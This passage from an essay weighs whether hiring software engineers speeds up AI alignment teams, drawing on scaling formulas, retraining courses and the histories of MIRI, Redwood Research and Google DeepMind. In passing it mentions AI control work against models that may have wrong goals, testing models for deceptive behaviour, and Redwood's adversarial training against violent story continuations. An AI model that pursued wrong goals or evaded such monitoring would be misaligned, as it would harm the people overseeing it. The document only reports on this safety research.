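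None of these comparisons establishes what happens when a lab hires an engineer. Open-source projects differ from alignment teams, and total output can rise even when output per person falls. The comparisons are also between teams of different sizes, whereas Brooks was writing about adding people to a project that was already late.

Brooks's reasoning applies most directly to an alignment team with a deadline, such as a safety evaluation due before a model's release. A team hiring for the next three years can make up the time spent training new engineers. Alignment experiments can also be easier to divide than an operating system. Seven people could train the seven versions of the house-seller model with little discussion if someone had already settled the data and scoring. The span formula still leaves out the coordination time Brooks describes, because it counts only conversations with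 the lead, and ten engineers on one shared codebase also have to talk to each other.

Experienced engineers can take over much of the training, which would ease the three-engineer limit in the earlier example. They can show a newcomer how the software works, but the lead may still have to explain why the experiment is worth doing.

### How much faster a project can go

Even a lead with time to spare can't speed up a project indefinitely by adding engineers, because engineering is only part of it. If engineering takes a share e of a project's time and becomes k times faster, the project speeds up by

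1 / ((1 − e) + e/k)

A ten-week project might have seven weeks of engineering and three weeks of choosing, designing and interpreting experiments, so e = 0.7. If engineering becomes three times faster, its seven weeks shrink to two and a third and the project takes five and a third weeks, a speed-up of about 1.9. If engineering took no time, the project would still take three weeks, so the speed-up cannot exceed about 3.3.

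| Engineering's share of project time | Speed-up if engineering is 3 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 10 |

The share has to include testing and debugging as well as writing code. Brooks's rule of thumb for software gave one-sixth of the schedule to coding and half to testing.

Tripling the number of engineers usually won't make k equal to 3, for the reasons Brooks gave. Hiring engineers enlarges a company, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rates enlarging a company by some factor with equally skilled people as much less valuable than speeding up everyone there by the same factor.

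The speed-up formula comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, made the underlying argument about machines with many processors, which still have to run some steps of a program one after another. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people usually use a bigger machine to run a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem faster. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had achieved speed-ups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for programs where Amdahl's formula would have allowed only about 110 to 200.

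A research team could make the same choice. In the ten-week project, it could keep the schedule and do three times as much engineering, or 21 weeks' worth at the old rate. Adding the three weeks of direction gives 24 weeks' work in ten, a 2.4-fold gain instead of a 1.9-fold one.

This works only if directing more experiments takes no longer. Gustafson's fixed steps, such as loading the program, take the same time however large the problem is. Interpreting more results often takes longer. A lead can read a chart summarizing 300 training runs almost as quickly as one summarizing 100, but if someone has to read the conversations to see whether the model was lying, three times as many conversations take three times as long.

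The formula also assumes that extra engineering can never replace direction. Sometimes it can. A lead who can't decide between several measures might ask an engineer to build and test them all. Thomas Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, uses a more general formula from economics that allows for this:

speed-up = [e × k^(σ − 1) + (1 − e)]^(1/(σ − 1))

The term σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When σ is 0, no replacement is possible and the equation reduces to the one above. For e = 0.7 and k = 3, raising σ to 0.5 increases the speed-up only from 1.9 to 2.0, but raises its limit from 3.3 to about 11. As σ approaches 1, the speed-up approaches 2.2, and at 1 there is no limit. The choice of formula therefore matters little for a team that hires a few engineers, but a lot for one with almost unlimited engineering capacity.

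Kwa argues that a σ of 0 can't be right for Anthropic. Its contributors, working with coding agents, merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had been half of their work and the other half a strict bottleneck, they could at most have doubled their code output. Kwa accepts that some of the increase may be wordier code or code that barely helps. Other people at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

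### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas treat engineers as interchangeable. Brooks cites a study of experienced programmers in which the best were about ten times as productive as the worst, and experience did not correlate with performance. A team may therefore gain more from replacing a weak hire with a strong one than from hiring as many engineers as the span formula allows, especially if the strong engineer also asks better questions.

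Computing power can also limit a project. Redwood Research estimates that progress in AI research and development varies with staff speed to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. On that estimate, making everyone three times faster without adding computing power would yield about 1.8 times the progress. Redwood Research considers these exponents quite uncertain, and the estimate is for AI development in general. An alignment team that experiments on small models may depend less on computing power.

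An engineer who builds shared infrastructure may need very little of any one lead's time. If the engineer's tool saves 20 researchers two hours a week each, the team gains 40 hours a week. Brooks described a similar saving in Harlan Mills's proposal for a programming team organized like a surgical team. One chief programmer designs and writes the software with the support of up to nine others, and the programming language specialist could serve two or three chiefs. The proposal differs importantly from the plan to hire research engineers in that Mills's chief wrote the code personally.

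Engineers can also improve the lead's ideas, but the span formula counts their questions only as time taken from the lead. An hour spent answering "shouldn't we also run this with the labels reversed?" could save a month of work on a false result. Brooks thought the gaps and inconsistencies in an idea become clear only when someone tries to build it. A lead who discourages questions to support more people will hear about fewer of those gaps.

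## How much mentoring a strong software engineer needs

A strong software engineer who joins an alignment team may need help learning the tools of machine learning, checking code and experiments, interpreting results, and choosing what to do next. The research lead doesn't have to provide all of it. Courses and colleagues can teach the tools, and an experienced research engineer can do much of the checking. It is harder for the lead to delegate help with interpreting results and choosing what to do next, and a software career prepares people least for these tasks.

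| Kind of help | What a software background supplies | What the engineer may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the tools | Programming, debugging, working in large codebases | Machine learning libraries, some mathematics, a feel for how training behaves |
| Checking code and experiments | Readable code, the habit of review | Knowing which small choices change a result and which comparison is missing |
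| Interpreting results | Suspicion of odd outputs | Statistics, and experience of what else could explain a score |
| Choosing what to do next | A good idea of what each option would cost to build | Research taste |

### What carries over from software

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is a long interview with two engineers who had moved into this kind of work, Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI's safety team and Catherine Olsson of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Both thought outsiders overestimated how much they had to learn before starting. Ziegler's daily work used basic probability, linear algebra and enough calculus to take gradients, the quantities that determine which way a training program adjusts a model. Olsson pointed out that software calculates gradients automatically, so an engineer mainly needs to understand what they are. An engineer who understands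 gradients will think to measure them when part of a model stops learning.

Some professional habits carry over to research better than others. Olsson wanted research code to be quick to change and easy to read, whereas engineers who write production code often aim to test it exhaustively. She thought people who could try things out quickly had a good chance of succeeding, even if they had learned to do so in an unrelated area. One of the more successful research engineers she knew had come from web startups.

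Experienced engineers also have skills that many junior researchers lack. Technical organizations told MATS Research that newcomers needed to get better at navigating large production codebases, understanding existing infrastructure quickly and judging how long a piece of code has to last. An engineer with ten years in industry has probably done all of this many times.

Experience with testing helps less with machine learning code than with other software. Ziegler found that he couldn't verify machine learning code with tests in the same way. Instead, he tried to make the code clear enough to check by reading it, and collected measurements that would look wrong if the program had a fault.

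### A fault that raises no error

A bug in an ordinary program often causes a crash or a failed test, but a training program with a bug often keeps running, and the model may still improve, though less than it should.

Ziegler ran into this while teaching himself. He and a housemate wrote their own version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and trained it to play Atari games. They couldn't get it to score nearly as well as the version in OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of such programs. They found and fixed some bugs, but a bigger cause was that the two programs prepared the game's images differently.

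The Baselines version turned the images gray, merged pairs of frames by keeping the brighter value of each pixel, and showed the model four merged images at a time. Merging matters because Atari games draw some objects only in every other frame, so a model that sees single frames can miss them. Four images together show which way things are moving. Olsson told Wiblin that papers often leave out details like these, so she preferred to study the published code line by line.

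The code did what its writers intended, so no error message could have revealed the problem. They noticed it only because they had someone else's score for comparison. Suppose their version had scored 200 points in a game where the Baselines version scored 400, and they had then tested a new training method that scored 300. The new method would have looked 50% better than their own version, even though it was 25% worse than the Baselines version.

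A very good programmer could make that mistake. Avoiding it takes the habit of asking what a well-tuned existing method would score. A new alignment experiment often has no published score to look up, so somebody has to think of the right comparison and build it. A colleague who had trained models on Atari games might have asked about the images within minutes, while Ziegler and his housemate spent two to ten days on each method they tried.

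### The case for fast entry

Ziegler prepared for his OpenAI interview in about six weeks. He had strong software skills but only basic knowledge of machine learning. He had started a doctorate at Stanford but went on leave after two weeks, partly because he had so much to catch up on and partly because he had no research agenda of his own.

Olsson used his preparation as a case study in a guide for other engineers, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). He first asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. He and his housemate then read 20 to 30 papers on reinforcement learning and implemented a handful of the main methods, testing each on an easy task before a harder one. To find bugs, they reread the code and tracked measurements such as entropy, which shows how varied a program's choices are. If entropy drops to almost zero early in training,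 the program has stopped trying alternatives, possibly because of a bug.

Reading and discussing a paper took about two hours, so the papers account for at most 60 hours. The pair spent most of their time getting programs to work. They also used very little of any research lead's time. Amodei gave advice, and the rest of the help came from each other, a reading list by an OpenAI researcher and public code. This suggests that a motivated engineer can learn the tools with almost no mentoring, which is encouraging for a team short of mentors.

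OpenAI hired Ziegler as the safety team's first research engineer. About four months later, he was mostly implementing the team's scientists' ideas, but he often decided which experiment to run next or how to make a method work better. He guessed that 75% of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's. He also believed he had taken over work from two of the scientists, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, giving them more time to think about the overall design. This is a new employee's account of his own usefulness, but it is quite specific about whose work he took over.

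Olsson left a neuroscience doctorate after three years. OpenAI tried her out by having her build an interface for one of its tools in her afternoons and evenings, then hired her as a software engineer. When Wiblin asked what share of software developers could make a similar move, she answered "most", though she admitted she might be wrong. She thought many engineers lacked the free time to retrain.

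Her guide described two kinds of engineering jobs on safety teams. The first required no machine learning, and she suggested that anyone who could pass a Google software engineering interview might apply at once. The second required experience building and debugging machine learning methods, which she expected to take at least 200 hours of focused practice, or five weeks of full-time work. She advised candidates to show their study plan to the team they hoped to join, because outsiders tend to prepare for far more than the job requires. 80,000 Hours added in 2022 that engineers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide had implied.

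Andy Jones's test is to contribute a feature or a serious bug fix to a major machine learning library. This is a good check of whether someone knows the tools and can work in a large codebase that other people wrote. A library's maintainers can say what a correct change would do, and automated tests can often confirm that it works, but nobody could have told the house-seller team in advance whether a lower deception score meant a more honest model. An engineer could pass Jones's test easily and still need a lot of help with that question. Jones treated the contribution as half of a test, and also wanted people to have thought carefully about where AI was heading.

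### Getting hired and working independently

Ziegler and Olsson were not typical software engineers. Both had studied at MIT and started doctorates. Ziegler's undergraduate research helped prove that a file system would never lose data, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another alignment organization, also offered him a job. A podcast about career changes is unlikely to feature engineers who studied for six weeks and then failed the interview.

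Both also stressed that they had been lucky. Olsson happened to leave her doctorate when OpenAI was hiring people like her, and she already knew Greg Brockman, one of its founders. Ziegler was able to spend a couple of months on something that might not work.

A job offer also doesn't show that someone can work alone. Ziegler thought OpenAI hired him mostly because he could quickly write reinforcement learning code that ran in the interview. It made sense to test this, since he would be doing it every day, but it didn't test how well he could interpret an ambiguous result.

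Olsson's experience is more informative about the longer term because she had been in the field for about two years. She had worked on a project of her own at Google Brain, with help from her manager and others, but she still didn't consider herself skilled at choosing a research direction and leading it alone. She was working on both. Two cases are too few to show how long it usually takes to learn these skills, but hers suggests that an engineer can be useful for years while somebody else helps to choose the direction.

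Ziegler gave a reason why this matters even for engineers who don't want to lead. He had noticed that the better he understood a project's goal, the better his small decisions became, including which number to try to improve.

### What retraining courses teach

Courses offer evidence about more people. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does alignment research, ran its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley in January 2022. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, the announcement from Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, described a planned three-week course for about 20 people, taught by engineers from alignment organizations. Twenty-eight people took part.

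Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* describes a bootcamp for people who could already program well and had about a year of university mathematics. Participants worked in pairs for about eight hours a day, on top of lectures and reading. In the first week they built an image-recognition model and a simple copy of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. In the second week they built the language model GPT-2. The third week covered reinforcement learning and how to split a large model's training across several processors, and an optional fourth week was for projects.

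Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who helped design MLAB's curriculum, preferred small exercises to replicating whole papers as Ziegler had, because people learn faster when they find out sooner whether their code works. He thought that alignment experiments required basically the same skills as understanding models in general, so MLAB mostly taught tools. Its main curriculum contained so little about alignment that some participants were surprised.

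Redwood hired three of the participants, made an offer to a fourth and hired three of the teaching assistants. About two-thirds of the participants were students who couldn't take a job right away, which left only about nine who could. Four offers is a lot for a group that size, but Redwood had chosen the participants from many more applicants than it had places for, and then had several weeks to watch them work. Some of MLAB's value to Redwood may have been in helping it assess job candidates.

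The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, or ARENA, based its curriculum partly on MLAB and still runs in London. Its latest course ran for five weeks in May and June 2026. After an optional week on the basics of neural networks, participants spent one week on the inner workings of language models, one on reinforcement learning, one on evaluations and one on a project. They programmed in pairs and could ask a teaching assistant for help.

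ARENA asked the 26 people who finished to rate their own skills out of 10 before and after. Their average ratings rose from 4.3 to 7.0 in PyTorch, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks.

Such self-ratings are a rough guide at best. Some participants in ARENA's September 2025 course realized as they learned more that they had overrated themselves at the start, so comparing their ratings before and after understated their progress. After the next course, ARENA found that about as many participants thought they had initially underrated themselves as overrated themselves.

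Some participants in the latest course wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Yet participants estimated that they could have learned the evaluations material on their own in 1.3 weeks, the shortest time for any part of the course. People seem to pick up the software for running evaluations quite easily, but find it harder to judge whether an evaluation is any good.

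### Job placement and productive work

ARENA's reports count how many participants had jobs in AI safety by the end, but not how well they did those jobs.

| Course began | Applications | Participants | Experienced software engineers | Confirmed full-time safety jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 10 with over four years | 4 |
| September 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 6 with over one year | 4 |
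| January 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 7 with at least one year | None reported; 4 people in hiring processes |
| May 2026 | 571 | 27, of whom 26 finished | 4 with over one year | 6 |

All six people with jobs in the last row had agreed to them before the course started, so those jobs don't show that the course helped people get hired. Another six were in hiring processes when it ended. ARENA calls two of these processes "counterfactual placements", meaning that they wouldn't have happened without the course, although neither person had a job yet. It expects to know more as others hear back from employers.

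The latest course also provides little evidence about retraining engineers, because only one participant was working as a software engineer when it began. Twelve had doctorates or were studying for them. The 2024 course is more relevant, since ARENA counted ten participants with more than four years as software engineers at top companies, but its report doesn't separate their job outcomes from those of the other participants.

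ARENA lists former participants who later became engineers at METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. Those employers are selective, so this is some evidence that the participants could do useful work. It doesn't show how much of that ability came from the course, or how much help they needed once hired. ARENA could measure the help they needed by asking supervisors, six months after each person started, how many hours a week they still spent helping that person and how often someone else had to correct the person's conclusions.

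Even without that evidence, courses can save research leads time because someone else does the teaching. If a new hire already knows how to train and debug a model, the lead can spend the first few weeks on the purpose of the research. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200, about $1 million, to support ARENA, one such course.

### Why three months may not reveal independence

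A fellowship should provide better evidence of an engineer's independence than a course because fellows spend months on a research project with an experienced mentor. But some employers told MATS Research that even three months is often too short to judge a fellow's independence.

You can't tell from a finished project who made the decisions. Suppose a mentor notices in a weekly meeting that an experiment lacks a baseline. The paper may turn out the same whether the fellow would have noticed the problem the next day or never. To find out which, the mentor would have to leave some mistakes unmentioned, which is bad for the project and a strange way to treat a fellow who has only three months.

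Other organizations suggested shorter work trials of four weeks, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. The two requests are compatible if employers want to learn different things. A month may be long enough to see whether someone writes good code and gets on with the team. It takes longer to see whether they can recognize a failing project and change course, because a project has to start failing first.

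MATS Research also passed on a proposal for mentors to rate fellows separately on research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence. Separate ratings would be particularly useful to a team hiring engineers, because a lead with time to spare might gladly take on a very fast engineer who needs guidance, while an overloaded lead should not.

The remark about three months concerns fellows whom employers were considering as researchers. An engineer who builds what others have designed doesn't need as much independence, so the remark is a weak objection to the claim that engineers can become useful within weeks. It is a much stronger reason not to let a new engineer run an ambiguous experiment alone just because their last project went well.

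### Which tasks need little mentoring

Infrastructure is the easiest place for a software engineer to start. In 2018 OpenAI's safety team of about six people opened a job for a software engineer with no machine learning experience. Ziegler expected that person to build a website for collecting human feedback, speed up training and help manage experiments. The people who use these tools can tell the engineer whether they work, so the research lead rarely has to.

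Someone still has to make sure the tool is worth building. Olsson had worked on Universe, an OpenAI project to let researchers train AI on almost any computer game. She thought researchers never adopted it because the games ran only in real time, which made training slow, and because many of the games were of uncertain quality. Better engineering within the same plan would not have solved those problems. A lead, or a few likely users, may need to spend some time on the plan and much less on the building.

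Engineers need a little more guidance with evaluation tools because someone has to decide what to measure. Olsson also built the system that tracked OpenAI's progress at the computer game Dota 2. The program learned by playing against itself, so it was always evenly matched and its results didn't show whether it was improving. The solution was to save versions from different points in training, play them against one another and compare their win rates. Once a team has settled on a method like that, an engineer can build and run it with little help.

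An engineer replicating a result has a target score, so they know something is wrong if they fall short of it. Scaling up a known method is similar because the engineer can check a large run against earlier small ones. Both tasks become harder when the results still don't match after the engineer has fixed every bug they can find. The original result may have been wrong, or the method may behave differently in a larger model, and finding out which is a research question.

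Olsson thought some fields were ready for engineers because their researchers agreed on the questions, the tools and what counts as progress. One was the study of adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a model misidentify them. An engineer who could read the papers and use the software could start work on new attacks and defenses straight away. But she also thought the field would soon have to move on, because few real attackers would alter an image in that way. An engineer with little guidance could have kept producing good work there after that work had stopped being very useful.

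Strong software engineers need the most mentoring on open-ended experiments with ambiguous results. These experiments have no target score, the right baseline may be unclear, and a surprising number could be a discovery or an error. The engineer will probably need to talk regularly with someone experienced, starting at the design stage, and to discuss even the results that look fine.

Replicating a published result is a good first task for a new engineer. Comparing their score with the published one will reveal many of the mistakes that would go unnoticed in an open-ended experiment, and how they explain any remaining gap will give the lead an early idea of how much help they need with interpretation.

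## What hiring engineers has done to teams' output

No alignment team seems to have published measurements of its output before and after hiring engineers. The public evidence comes mainly from three organizations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, recruited engineers for a research program it largely abandoned in 2020. Redwood Research hired people to carry out other researchers' ideas, grew quickly and then shrank. Google DeepMind's safety team increasingly wants engineers because it has more ideas than it can put into practice.

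Counting experiments wouldn't be enough to measure what engineers add. A team's useful output also depends on whether the experiments were worth doing:

useful results = experiments completed × share that prove useful

Suppose a team completes 10 experiments a year and half prove useful. It hires engineers and completes 20, but its research leads have less time to think about each one, and only a quarter prove useful. The team still gets five useful results a year and pays more for them. If the idea behind the program is wrong, almost none of the experiments may prove useful, and more engineers will mostly help the team find out sooner that the idea is wrong.

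Teams also tend to hire when something else is changing. MIRI recruited engineers because it had adopted a new kind of research, and Redwood hired most of its staff while it was working on its first projects, so neither team's output before the hiring is a clean baseline. A lab with several similar teams could run a better test by giving some of them engineers a year earlier than the others. It could then ask people outside those teams which results had changed what the lab did.

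MIRI once graded its own progress, but only in mathematical research, not on the projects the engineers had joined. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, who led the mathematical research, predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. His predictions added up to 12, and the grades he later gave the published work added up to 8. MIRI made no predictions for the following year because it couldn't tell how much of its work it would publish.

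### MIRI's attempt to grow

MIRI had long depended on what it called a relatively atypical breed of mathematician. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI, hoping to make systems that people could understand and direct more easily than those ordinary machine learning produces. Its staff would write software to test their ideas, and build tools that let them do so quickly.

Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, argued in a strategy update that this made research progress "more scalable", because excellent engineers from many backgrounds could now speed it up. MIRI had previously required new researchers to match its research taste very closely, but now thought it could relax that requirement somewhat. It wanted people as skilled as a very good Google programmer, but they didn't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience.

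MIRI's plan resembled the current proposal in that MIRI thought the new research required skills that were "a lot easier to hire for". It set out to add ten research staff by the end of 2019 and spent heavily on finding them. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for programmers and computer scientists and hosted nine research interns for about two and a half months each. Of that year's workshop participants, one joined MIRI full-time and four became interns.

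| Year | Research staff added since late 2017 | MIRI's total spending | MIRI's account of the new research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | $3.75 million | Steady, but significantly slower than it wanted |
| 2019 | 8 | About $6 million | Steady, but slower than expected |
| 2020 | 9 expected by February | Slightly over $7.4 million | Largely failed |

MIRI budgeted $2.1 million for 2017. The later totals cover the whole organization, including a new office in 2018 and moving staff during the pandemic in 2020, so they overstate what it spent on this research.

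In November 2018, Buck Shlegeris, who was then recruiting for MIRI, wrote that it would hire dozens of engineers if it could and would probably manage about ten over the next year. It hired about five, although by December 2019 it had nearly met its target for research staff of all kinds (MIRI, 2019).

Buck Shlegeris said he had come to think MIRI needed to be pickier about engineers' technical ability. The work involved a lot of abstract computer science, and much of the code used advanced features of Haskell, a programming language that helps people who understand it well but slows others down. Small differences in skill therefore led to large differences in output. MIRI also wanted to get to know candidates through internships and trials before offering them permanent jobs, which delayed some hires.

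His other explanation is more relevant to the shortage of research leads. MIRI had a flat management structure, so engineers had to make many judgment calls about what to work on and how. To do this well, they had to understand the whole research program and how their work fitted into it. Shlegeris thought that with more management capacity, MIRI could plausibly have hired engineers who were "great in many ways" but lacked some of the specific strengths it required.

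MIRI had expected engineers to make its research easier to expand, but it had too few managers and could use only engineers who needed little guidance. It tried to make up for scarce management time by hiring people with a very low q in the span formula. Such people are much harder to find than good programmers, and they are probably also the most capable of leading research themselves.

At the end of 2020, MIRI (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's implementation, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the underlying theory.

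Those causes would have different implications for hiring. If the implementation was at fault, better engineers or better management might have saved the project. This explanation has some support, because MIRI had already attributed some of its slow progress in 2018 to the usual difficulties of developing software. If the theory was wrong, the engineers could have done everything well and still produced nothing that worked. Hiring ten of them instead of five might then have helped MIRI reach its verdict a year earlier, which would have been useful to people who believed they had a deadline.

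Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations because MIRI kept most of the research private and changed other things at the same time. In 2020 many of its researchers moved to quieter areas and lived and worked in groups, which MIRI reported had shortened the time between trying an idea and learning from it. MIRI said the biggest change of course to come out of this arrangement was its decision to turn away from the 2017 research. The failure therefore isn't good evidence that engineers don't help, though it is better evidence that a flat organization will struggle to hire many of them.

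### Redwood's plan to carry out other people's ideas

In October 2021, Redwood Research had ten staff and a plan that separated ideas from execution more clearly than MIRI's had. It would ask alignment researchers across the field for project ideas, choose those with a convincing theoretical case, hire researchers and engineers to help carry them out, and provide the management. It had no active plans to do much theoretical research of its own.

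Redwood's leaders didn't think most of the projects they wanted to do required top machine learning researchers. They compared their team's expertise with that of an OpenAI group that had trained a language model to summarize text using human feedback. Daniel Ziegler, the engineer who had prepared for his OpenAI interview in six weeks, was one of Redwood's most experienced people in machine learning.

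In its main project at the time, Redwood tried to train a fiction-writing language model never to continue a story by describing someone getting hurt. The team paid people to search for passages that led the model to do so, then trained the model on what they found, a method called adversarial training.

Redwood used violence in stories as a test case. It wanted to find out whether this kind of training could make a particular failure extremely rare, because a single failure by a powerful AI system might do terrible harm. It also hoped to work out the practical details before anyone tried more advanced versions, such as giving AI tools to the people searching for failures.

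In September 2022 Redwood's staff wrote that the training had left the model well short of their reliability target. They still found descriptions of injuries in random samples of its output, when no one was trying to elicit them.

Much of Redwood's published research was on interpretability, and it temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to apply its methods in a program called REMIX. Its own research staff peaked at about 15, including people on work trials, and had fallen to ten by March 2023. By then, around ten people had left, and Redwood had received about $21 million, roughly two-thirds of it for its own operations and the rest for a shared office.

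REMIX illustrates how quickly temporary staff can use up mentoring time. If 40 people each need two hours of help a week, they take up all the mentoring time of four leads who can each spare 20 hours. Redwood had only 10 to 15 researchers of its own, and few of them had led machine learning research.

### The argument over what went wrong

In March 2023 an anonymous group, including two technical safety researchers, published a long critique of Redwood, arguing that it lacked senior machine learning researchers. Its most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the group considered comparable to having just finished a doctorate. Shlegeris had three years' experience as a software engineer and a limited background in machine learning research. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who were more experienced, advised Redwood part-time.

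The critics thought a senior team would have predicted the adversarial training result. Researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to make image models withstand deliberate attacks, and on one standard test the best models still got fewer than half the images right after an attacker had changed them almost imperceptibly. Redwood's problem was harder because its attackers could write any passage they liked. The critics believed the team needed a new insight before it started, and could have saved a lot of time and money by reading more and consulting specialists.

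They also blamed the lack of senior researchers for at least two changes of direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs. They had the impression from conversations that many REMIX projects failed in predictable ways because they had too little guidance.

Some of this is hard to check. The critics stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers, and they warned readers not to assume they were unbiased. They judged Redwood's output partly by comparing its best paper with excellent papers by PhD students and independent researchers, which they admitted they had cherry-picked. They also noted that Redwood received about 3.5 times as much funding as a Berkeley research center and, in their opinion, didn't produce 3.5 times as much. But the two had about the same number of researchers working on similar problems, and Redwood looked better by that measure.

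Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed that its output was too low. He mainly blamed the shape of the organization and weak management, and he called "trying to scale up too quickly" its most important error so far. Redwood had grown before it knew exactly what kind of research it wanted to produce, which put pressure on inexperienced managers. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who were close to the organization, had warned him about this several times. He had worried that waiting for more clarity would slow Redwood's learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong.

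Thomas rejected other parts of the critique. He didn't accept that Redwood had misunderstood the field, because it had reviewed the research on adversarial attacks and discussed its plans with experts before starting. He also thought the critics had overlooked Redwood's most important work, causal scrubbing, a method for testing whether an explanation of a model's inner workings is correct.

Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, disagreed with the critics about how to judge ambitious research. He pointed out that almost any such project will look doomed in hindsight if it fails, and that people had told him to drop several of his own most successful projects. He thought the problem was interesting and described Redwood's failures as "ones of execution and not of problem selection". The critics replied that they objected only to starting on the problem without a new approach, not to the problem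 itself.

Most of the execution mistakes Steinhardt described came from research direction rather than engineering, so his verdict is not much evidence that Redwood needed better engineers. The team had pursued two ambitious goals at once instead of starting with the simplest version of the more important one. After its first paper, it tried simpler experiments for several months before giving up, and he thought it should have done so after one or two. It was also stuck for a few weeks on what turned out to be a standard problem under another name, partly because it didn't know the literature well enough.

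Steinhardt, who advised the project and saw the work closely, thought the design of the tests and the decision about when to stop hurt it much more than the code did. Nobody in the exchange blamed the failure on bad code. Steinhardt had a stake in defending the project, but he was quite willing to list its faults.

This exposes a weakness in Redwood's original plan. An outside researcher can supply a project idea, but a part-time adviser can't make all the smaller decisions that follow, such as what to test first, what a disappointing result means and whether to carry on. Steinhardt thought Shlegeris was stronger conceptually than most people with machine learning doctorates but weaker at experiments, and would do best alongside a good experimental researcher. So Redwood probably needed at least one more person to direct experiments day to day before it needed more people to run them.

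The exchange doesn't settle how much the engineers added. The adversarial training project succeeded by academic standards, because a leading machine learning conference accepted the paper. Reviewers seemed to like its focus on a rule that people had defined, which Redwood considered the less important of its two goals. A tally of papers would count the project as output, but Redwood considered it a failure. Nobody knows what a smaller Redwood would have achieved in the same two years, so Thomas's view that it grew too fast remains an informed opinion about a single organization.

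### Why Google DeepMind wants more implementers

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety team, told Wiblin in an interview recorded on December 4, 2025 that the team had many ideas and knew what it needed to do, but found it harder to put those ideas into practice. Over the previous year or two, he said, it had come to need more people who were happy to "do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. This meant putting more weight on software engineering and less on machine learning research.

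The difficulty is that Google DeepMind trains one set of weights, the numbers that determine how a Gemini model behaves, to do many things. The model has to follow instructions, work in many languages, run quickly and behave safely, and Shah guessed that there were about 100 such requirements. Training the model on new examples to make it safer changes weights that it also uses for other tasks, so it may get worse at something with no obvious connection to safety.

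A rough calculation shows why this happens so often. Suppose a safety change has only a 1% chance of harming any one requirement, there are 100 requirements, and the chances are independent. The probability that it harms at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

so nearly two out of three changes would cause trouble somewhere. If engineers could reduce the risk for each requirement to 0.1%, only about one change in ten would. Real requirements overlap, so these figures are only illustrative, but a team can be very careful about each requirement and still run into side effects most of the time.

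Finding the side effects is itself difficult. If the team runs 100 tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a drop by luck, it should expect about five false alarms from a harmless change. Someone has to repeat the tests to work out which drops are real, then trace those to their cause.

Shah gave the example of a dataset that improves safety but for some reason makes the model worse at something unrelated, so the team can't use it. An engineer might remove some of the examples, use fewer overall or mix in other data, and then has to run all the tests again. This work doesn't require new ideas about alignment, but it can determine whether a safety improvement reaches users.

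Some safety measures avoid most of these problems. Filters that check a model's inputs and outputs are much easier to update, because a company can change them without changing the model's weights. But filters can't fix everything. Methods that need several parts of the system to work together are harder to introduce, because several teams have to agree to them and maintain them. According to Shah, these constraints mean a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time.

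Shah's account is the best available case for hiring engineers, because he runs the team and explains what the engineers would do. But he described what the team lacked and didn't report how many safety improvements it had made before and after hiring engineers. The limit of a few changes at a time may come partly from crowded schedules and the number of people who must agree, and more engineers on the safety team would help less with those problems.

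Shah also looked for research taste and conceptual ability in engineers, because they have to build good tests and avoid tuning a change so closely to those tests that it works nowhere else. When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named Redwood's work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they have the wrong goals. Google DeepMind already had plenty of ideas and had planned to monitor its models, but it found Redwood's way of thinking about the problem useful, especially the distinction between models a company can trust and models it can't.

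Shah's priorities also depend on his view of the risk. He considers it plausible but unlikely that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals, and he thinks fairly ordinary methods will probably prevent it. If he is right, making obvious improvements to Gemini is an excellent use of engineers. Soares and his colleagues at MIRI thought alignment might need entirely new foundations. If it does, Google DeepMind's engineers could make every planned improvement without side effects and still leave the most serious problem unsolved.

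### Flat and tall research teams

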